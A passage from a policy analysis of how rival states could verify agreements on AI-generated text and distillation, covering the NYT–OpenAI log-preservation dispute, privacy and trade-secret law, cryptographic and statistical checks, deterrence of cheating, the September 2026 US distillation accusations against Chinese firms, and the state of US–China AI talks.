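The nearest precedent for a duty to keep the text itself comes from the publishers' copyright case, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The New York Times and other newspapers wanted OpenAI's logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if users asked for their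 deletion or privacy laws required it.

OpenAI normally erases deleted chats and developers' API prompts and answers within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most developers. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu accounts, or developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose text OpenAI never stores.

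In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order required it to disregard commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses, educational institutions and governments. Wang declined to reconsider on 16 May. Later that month she told OpenAI that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The court turned down a few users who tried to join the case. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

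The duty ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. OpenAI also had to go on saving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains that the publishers had named.

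### The 20 million chats that the publishers received

The publishers eventually received a different set of conversations, which OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes as a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, before the order was issued. OpenAI says the Times originally demanded 1.4 billion chats. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, says the initial request was for 120 million, and that OpenAI itself proposed 20 million but later offered only the chats that matched the publishers' articles.

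In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. Later that month, OpenAI (2025) asked for the order to be set aside, arguing that even by the publishers' account, at most 0.006% of the sample (about 1,200 chats) might be relevant. Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. According to Lee, the judges thought that chats without copied articles could still show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. They considered users sufficiently protected because OpenAI would remove identifying details and a court order restricted who could see the chats.

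*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* questioned whether removing names would be enough, as did other critics. They had some reason for doubt. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries under numbers instead of names, and New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. A long chat often contains more clues to a person's identity than a list of searches.

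In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI apparently complied, since PPC Land says the experts' reports drew on 108 million conversations. In the original 20 million, OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies.

*OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that the publishers say the sample was practically unusable because of about 19 billion redactions. That would average about 950 per conversation. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) asks the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, partly because OpenAI allegedly failed to preserve logs. OpenAI denied violating a preservation order, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions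 Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). As of 2 November, the judge had not ruled on the main copyright questions, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### How much the case says about a permanent duty

A large provider can evidently start keeping deleted text at short notice. The case also shows how people come to request stored logs that were not created for them. The 20 million chats came from OpenAI's ordinary logs, and a lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't have collected all that data.

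The order is a poor model for an agreement on generated data because it captured consumers' recipes and relationship advice but exempted many of the business customers most likely to run bulk jobs. A useful rule would do nearly the opposite. The later arrangement, which applied only to accounts at named domains, is closer to what an agreement needs.

The case also provides no evidence about counts. OpenAI fought over keeping and handing over text, and even offered the publishers high-level data on how people had used ChatGPT in the sample. The order bound one company for a few months in a domestic lawsuit. A permanent duty with foreign inspectors would raise stronger privacy objections, though it could be much narrower.

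Companies and customers would adapt to a permanent retention duty. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the order might drive paying developers to providers with firmer retention promises. Even if all providers had the same duty, those customers could run an open-weight model on their own chips. OpenAI responded to the order by announcing work on encryption that would make chats inaccessible even to OpenAI. If such encryption became normal, a provider might have no readable text to show an inspector.

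### Privacy law, contracts and trade secrets

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to collect only the personal data its purpose requires, and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. A law can create a new purpose, such as verifying a treaty, but the duty it imposes has to be proportionate. The regulation protects people rather than companies, so it would cover logs of what people typed but mostly wouldn't apply to a return stating that an insurer generated 20 billion tokens.

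Records can invade users' privacy even if they leave out the text. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years, though not of what people said. The court later allowed such blanket retention only against serious threats to national security and for a limited time. Governments might argue that secret stockpiles of training data are such a threat, but a permanent log of every user would still be hard to defend.

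An AI treaty would help in one respect, because it could explicitly let foreign courts and authorities compel a company to hand over Europeans' data. The regulation generally doesn't allow this without an international agreement.

Contracts are easier to override. OpenAI already reserves the right to keep deleted text when the law requires it, and a statute could require it to keep zero-retention customers' text too. But hospitals and law firms may have bought the service because it stores nothing. As a compromise, the provider could keep only token counts and hashes while the customer kept the text. Inspectors would then depend on the customer to hand over the text.

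Trade-secret law usually protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Monthly volumes and filtering rates would often qualify. Confidential disclosure to an authority doesn't normally end this protection, but a leak can, and a company would have little chance of winning compensation from a rival state. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising confidentiality. The government owed nothing for data that Monsanto had submitted knowing that disclosure was possible, so an agreement should specify in advance who will see what.

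American providers could also raise constitutional objections, which a treaty can't override. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches of business records. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that makes banks keep records and report large cash transactions, which is probably the best precedent for a generation threshold of 10 billion tokens. But a log of every customer looks more like a New York City law that required Airbnb and similar companies to report on all their hosts every month. A federal judge blocked that law in 2019, and the city later accepted a narrower version.

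The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and similar content. Reporting a token count is less controversial than that, but a duty to state the purpose of each dataset might be easier to challenge. No court seems to have considered either requirement.

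### What verifiers lose when companies reveal less

Companies could report in bands, for instance 10 to 100 billion tokens or 100 billion to 1 trillion. In the made-up returns above, this would hide both the revenue growth and the new client, because every figure for answers to customers falls in the same band. It wouldn't hide the training run, which moves the last column up a band in March and back down in May. The verifier could no longer check that the categories add up to the total. A provider could also go from 110 to 990 billion tokens without changing its band.

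Delaying reports by six months would make them much less useful to competitors, since the new client would already have signed and the new model would probably be out. However, a verifier who waited that long could document a violation but not stop it, as with annual returns. It would be better to report promptly to a small group of inspectors and release the figures to everyone else later.

A national authority could receive the full returns and pass on only totals, as with chemicals. This would protect companies from foreign competitors, but foreign inspectors couldn't see individual jobs or notice one that the authority had left out.

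A company could also submit only a commitment, a hash that fixes the figure, and reveal the figure if another state challenged it. The hash would have to include a long random number. Otherwise, if a return is below 1 trillion tokens and rounded to the nearest million, there are only a million possible figures, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in seconds to find the match. Some commitments can also be combined without opening them:

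*commitment to a × commitment to b = commitment to (a + b)*

An inspector could use this to check that the hidden categories add up to a hidden total, and the company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the total is below the threshold. Both checks would work equally well with false figures. The main loss is early warning, because an inspector who sees only sealed numbers has no reason to challenge any particular one. Random challenges would help, but they would also expose honest companies' figures.

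Another possibility is to let software read the conversations and report only general patterns. Anthropic's Clio, which it described in December 2024, works roughly like this:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. A program groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a description of each group.
4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and analysts see the rest.

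Clio has helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were generating spam, although no single conversation looked suspicious. This is encouraging for linking accounts. But one controller with a few accounts could run a huge job, and the fourth step might discard that job to protect the customer's privacy.

Urania, which Google researchers presented in 2025, adds a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The published results have to look nearly the same with or without any one contributor's data, which usually means adding random noise. For a simple total, the average size of the noise is:

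*noise = largest possible contribution ÷ ε*

Here ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. Suppose ε is 1. Protecting people who generate up to 1 million tokens each requires noise of about 1 million tokens, which hardly matters next to a 10-billion-token threshold. Protecting customers who generate up to 10 billion each requires noise of about 10 billion, as large as the job an inspector is looking for. The method could therefore protect ordinary users with almost no effect on verification, but it can't hide large customers and still reveal large jobs.

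With any of these tools, the provider's own software might also miss things. Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* that the publishers accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years whether it could search its logs and training data for their articles. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false". Whoever is right, an inspector who receives only search results can't tell what the search missed, and neither can the publishers.

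### Are counts alone harmless?

Supporters of reporting can argue that token counts expose very little. Providers already count tokens for billing, and Google and the Chinese government publish their totals. At a threshold of 10 billion tokens, most declarations would come from companies and very few from private individuals. Employers already tell tax offices what each worker earns, which most people would consider far more personal. On this view, the remaining risk is commercial, and ordinary confidentiality rules can handle it.

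The opposing argument is that an agreement can't be limited to counts. To apply a threshold to a controller, a provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same controller, which requires examining the payment details and internet addresses of people who will never come near the threshold. Inspectors may also be unable to expose a false count without looking at the text, so they will ask for it. Once the law makes providers keep the text, the police, intelligence agencies and people with lawsuits will ask for it too. Deleting a chat might begin to look suspicious, as Stein's remark about copyright suggests.

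This argument is convincing against a duty to keep everyone's text, but less convincing against counts for large customers. An agreement could require stored text only from controllers that pass the threshold and keep output for training, and it could forbid any other use of the records. A company that spread its job over thousands of small consumer accounts would then leave no text for inspectors to examine. A later government could also repeal the ban on other uses, so the records should have a fixed deletion date.

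## Whether rival states could rely on records supplied by companies

Anthropic and Moonshot are competitors, so each has a reason to expose the other's false records. But under an agreement between the United States and China, a company's own government might want the company's records to be false. That government also controls the courts, auditors and national inspectors who would normally catch the company.

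### A government and its companies on the same side

Cankaya designed the monitoring system described earlier for the case in which a government and all its companies cheat together. He also assumes the worst about the verifier, that it is another government with its own companies and wants to use the checks to steal the other side's model weights, code and training data.

Collusion makes many of the earlier cross-checks useless. Suppose a provider generates 300 billion tokens in a year and declares 200 billion. Normally the data centre's invoices, the electricity company's readings or the customers' own declarations might reveal the gap. But if all these companies answer to the same ministry, it can tell them what to write, and the records will agree. The evidence then has to come from a source the government doesn't control, such as a foreign chip supplier, a foreign customer, an employee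 who discloses the real figures, or a device installed by the other state.

Even a state that complies has good reason to turn away an inspector who might leave with its best model, so states will limit how much of this evidence they allow. Cankaya therefore wants a system that leaves the monitored site as secure as before, and that either catches evasion with high probability or leaves room only for evasion too small to matter. He asks readers how much would be too small to matter. For generated text, that threshold could be very low, since a thousand well-chosen examples improved one model's mathematics.

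### When cheating stops being worth it

No verifier could make secret generation impossible, and Cankaya doesn't try to. He borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary will cheat, but only if it expects to stay hidden. It stays honest when:

*chance of detection × cost of discovery > gain from cheating*

The verifier's job is easier because a state that wants to stay in the agreement must avoid even one failure, whereas a hacker who doesn't mind being noticed can keep trying. The state could practise beforehand on a copy of the monitoring equipment, as Cankaya concedes. But it couldn't simply break the real equipment, because the verifier would notice if a device stopped transmitting. It would have to keep the device sending believable hashes.

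Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values a secret dataset of 10 billion tokens at $10 billion and expects discovery to cost it $40 billion in lost trade and retaliation. Cheating then pays if the chance of detection is below 25%. The chances in the first two rows come from the earlier calculation for a service of DeepSeek's size.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Expected cost | Does cheating pay? |
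|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random checks a year | 15% | $6 billion | Yes |
| 3,000 random checks a year | 39% | $15.6 billion | No |
| 3,000 checks, but the state can explain away half the findings | 19.5% | $7.8 billion | Yes |
| The job runs at an undeclared site | 5% (a guess) | $2 billion | Yes |

The penalty for being caught is the hardest of these numbers to defend. Sanctions on a large economy also hurt whoever imposes them, so a state may doubt that its rivals would impose them. If its leaders believe that the winner of an AI race will dominate everyone else, the gain from cheating may look larger than any penalty. The formula also treats a state as one careful decision-maker, but a ministry or company that cheats without telling the leadership may gain a lot and bear very little of the penalty.

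### Fraud or a faulty chip

A recorded answer might differ from its rerun because the provider lied about the model, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or because the checking software mishandled an unusual case, and the failed check alone can't establish which. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The threat of discovery deters much less if a cheat can blame every mismatch on the equipment, but the agreement will soon collapse if the other side treats every mismatch as a violation. He cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical signs.

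Accidental mismatches could easily outnumber those caused by cheating. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that verifiers make 3,000 checks a year at each of 20 providers, and that one check in 10,000 fails by accident. That gives six accidental mismatches a year. If one provider is a DeepSeek-sized service hiding 10 billion tokens, its false records add about 0.5 more on average, so only about one mismatch in 13 comes from cheating.

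Waiting for several mismatches at the same provider doesn't solve this. If the faults are independent, an honest provider would have three or more in a year only about once in 280 years. But the cheating provider has only about a 5% chance of reaching three in a year, so waiting for three would nearly always miss it.

A better response to the first mismatch would be to open more records from the same machines and week. If the hidden job accounts for a tenth of those records, 20 more checks have an 88% chance of finding another false one. An honest provider has about a 0.2% chance of a second accidental failure. A careful cheat could defeat this by spreading its false records thinly over all its machines. A software bug could also make a whole week of honest records fail the checks, though engineers from both sides could usually reproduce it.

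To rely on company records, rival states would need to know how often checks on those records raise false alarms. Cankaya recommends testing the system before anyone relies on it, to find out which false alarms it typically produces and why.

### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. No treaty required anyone to keep or share records, but the dispute is a useful test of how one government responds to another's claims about AI usage.

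In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The White House made a similar accusation in April, and OpenAI and Anthropic had done so earlier, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the September advisory contained more detail.

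Much of that detail consists of lists of models and skills. For DeepSeek, the agencies list 12 American models and nine skills, such as legal work and creative writing. For Moonshot, they list 18 models. These two sections give no account numbers, sample prompts or token counts, and they don't explain how the agencies know, so a reader can't tell how much of the case depends on company records. The providers' logs could show which models answered and how often, as Anthropic's own published figures do. Claims about which Chinese model trained on the answers, or what officials in Beijing knew, would need another source, perhaps intelligence.

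Outsiders can check a few points against public information, and some look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek used the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both on the list, came out in August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the stated period.

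Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so OpenAI wouldn't normally have a log of who used it.

These look like careless editing and don't show that the accusation is false, but a government that wants to dismiss it could easily point to them. A watermark test probably wouldn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic started marking text only with models released from August 2026, after most of the alleged copying.

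China's commerce ministry responded the next day, calling the claims groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence.

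Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and AP got no immediate response from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. Reporters found no Chinese usage records to compare with the American claims. The ministry's comparison with American companies is only partly fair, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows distillation but the American providers' terms forbid it.

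Records kept under a treaty would have helped somewhat. If American providers had sent hashes of their logs to a neutral body each month, they could now prove that the entries existed before the dispute began. They still couldn't prove that the entries were true, because a provider could write the prompts itself and log them under invented accounts. Requiring each request to carry a customer's digital signature, which the provider couldn't produce, would rule this out. But the Chinese companies allegedly bought access through resellers, so the signatures would identify only the resellers.

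The advisory recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to make the copied text less useful. This would also interfere with verification, because a rerun of the declared model wouldn't reproduce an altered answer, and the mismatch would look like fraud. The provider could avoid this by logging every alteration, but it would then have to show Chinese inspectors which customers it had deliberately given worse answers.

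### Imperfect declarations, independent capture or refusal

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are the most willing to accept imperfect evidence. They describe ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, and argue that several flawed methods can make up for one another's weaknesses. Five of the ten need no permission from the suspected state: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Economists have used energy monitoring to check whether China exaggerated its growth, comparing its electricity use with the reported figures.

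Declarations fit well with this approach because the other evidence can contradict them. A satellite photograph of a large data centre means more if the state has declared that it has none there.

Most of these methods, however, are far too coarse to track generated text. If observers could estimate the power use of a 100-megawatt data centre to within 5%, that margin would still cover 4,000 chips, at the earlier figure of about 1.25 kilowatts per H100. Those chips could generate almost 1 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output a day at the speed LMSYS measured. Financial intelligence looks more useful against distillation through resellers, since somebody has to pay for thousands of accounts.

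Cankaya thinks that coarse totals reveal too little and wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model, captured by devices that the verifier helped to install. Verifiers could then check compliance with almost any rule, including rules that negotiators add later. This is the only one of these approaches designed to withstand full collusion, but it requires the most from the state under inspection.

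Baker and colleagues combine the two approaches. They separate the question of whether declared computing was used as claimed from the question of whether any computing went undeclared, and propose six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

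In principle, any one of the six layers could verify compliance by itself if it were complete. The three that depend on people could start soonest. The other three will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers solve a long list of problems, so early verification would depend heavily on spies and informants. This would give an advantage to states with tight control over their engineers.

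States may refuse all of these measures. Wasil and colleagues warn that governments could see inspections as an intrusion on privacy and sovereignty, especially when relations are tense. In a July 2025 report that rates several kinds of agreement, Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the openness needed to prove compliance seems to make a state less secure. They call this the central political challenge for some agreements.

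| Example of an agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

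A rule on generated text belongs in the fourth row, but the "yes" there seems optimistic because the rule would also have to cover small sites and open-weight models.

Governments sometimes change their minds. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways to verify missiles eventually helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. Baker and colleagues think a frightening AI incident could bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. They also suggest that, as a more ordinary incentive, the United States could loosen its bans on chip exports if it could verify how buyers used the chips. China might find that offer more attractive now that the November rule restricts its companies' rentals abroad.

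### Arrangements that need less trust

Rival governments could compare matched declarations from sellers and buyers. For example, an American provider might report that it sold 20 billion tokens to a Chinese company, and the company would report to Beijing that it bought 20 billion. The two governments have opposing interests, so neither could easily change its figure without the other noticing. Like the two-sided declarations suggested earlier, this method doesn't cover text that its producer keeps. Some American providers also don't allow Chinese companies to use their models, so a truthful buyer would have to admit breaking the provider's terms. An agreement would need to protect such buyers from penalties or let them buy some output openly.

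Under joint inspection, inspectors from both sides would visit sites in both countries. Cankaya suggests that the host could insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. He also suggests sensors that continuously monitor who enters a data centre, which devices they touch, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. The sensors would send the verifier only an alarm. If each side visited the same number of sites, an inspector who stole secrets would also put his own country's secrets at risk. Joint teams would be good at checking declared buildings, but they would need a tip-off to find undeclared ones.

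A registry run by a neutral third party would store the hash and date of every declaration, so neither side could rewrite old records, though either could still file false ones. The registry would need very little confidential information. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations on private data without revealing it. In theory, this could also settle disputes over failed checks. But Cankaya doesn't want confidential data to leave the monitored site even in encrypted form, and a state that shares his worry would probably accept the registry but refuse the data centre.

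**Agreed steps after a mismatch.** Both sides would decide in advance what happens when a check fails, for instance:

1. Within a day, every checking cluster repeats the failed check.
2. Within three days, the provider opens more records from the same machines and week.
3. Within two weeks, engineers from both sides examine the chips and software.
4. If they can't agree on a cause, a panel with members from other countries hears both governments.
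5. The panel records a fault, a violation or an unresolved case. An unresolved case leads to more frequent checks at that provider.

The deadlines are illustrative, but without any, a cheat could delay the investigation until the data had been moved. Baker and colleagues note that a state's refusal to cooperate can itself count as a violation, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that a state that refuses is hiding something. Under such a rule, the panel would only have to show that the provider didn't open the records by the deadline, without having to prove what the text was for.

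The agreed steps seem the most valuable of the four, and writing them down would take almost no effort. With them, the US and Chinese governments could also have done more in September than issue statements.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but mostly about easier subjects than whether to rely on company records. After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify.

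The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two countries to use their talks to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command. A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

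Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States issued its rule on renting chips abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but this seems unconfirmed.

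It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November session. The two countries' new trade board did meet by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, which reported that the two leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

Neither verification nor reporting of generated text appears to have been on the agenda at any of these meetings. That is unsurprising, since Harack and colleagues think states can already share knowledge about risks. Even the human-control pledge would be very hard to check, because it concerns military systems.

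The plan to exchange testing practice could still be a starting point. Each government could run an open-weight model on a small cluster, add some false entries to the log, and let the other side look for them. Neither would have to reveal a secret model or a customer's conversation. Both would learn how many false entries the checks catch and how many accurate ones they wrongly flag. Negotiators would need both figures before they could agree on what a mismatch means.
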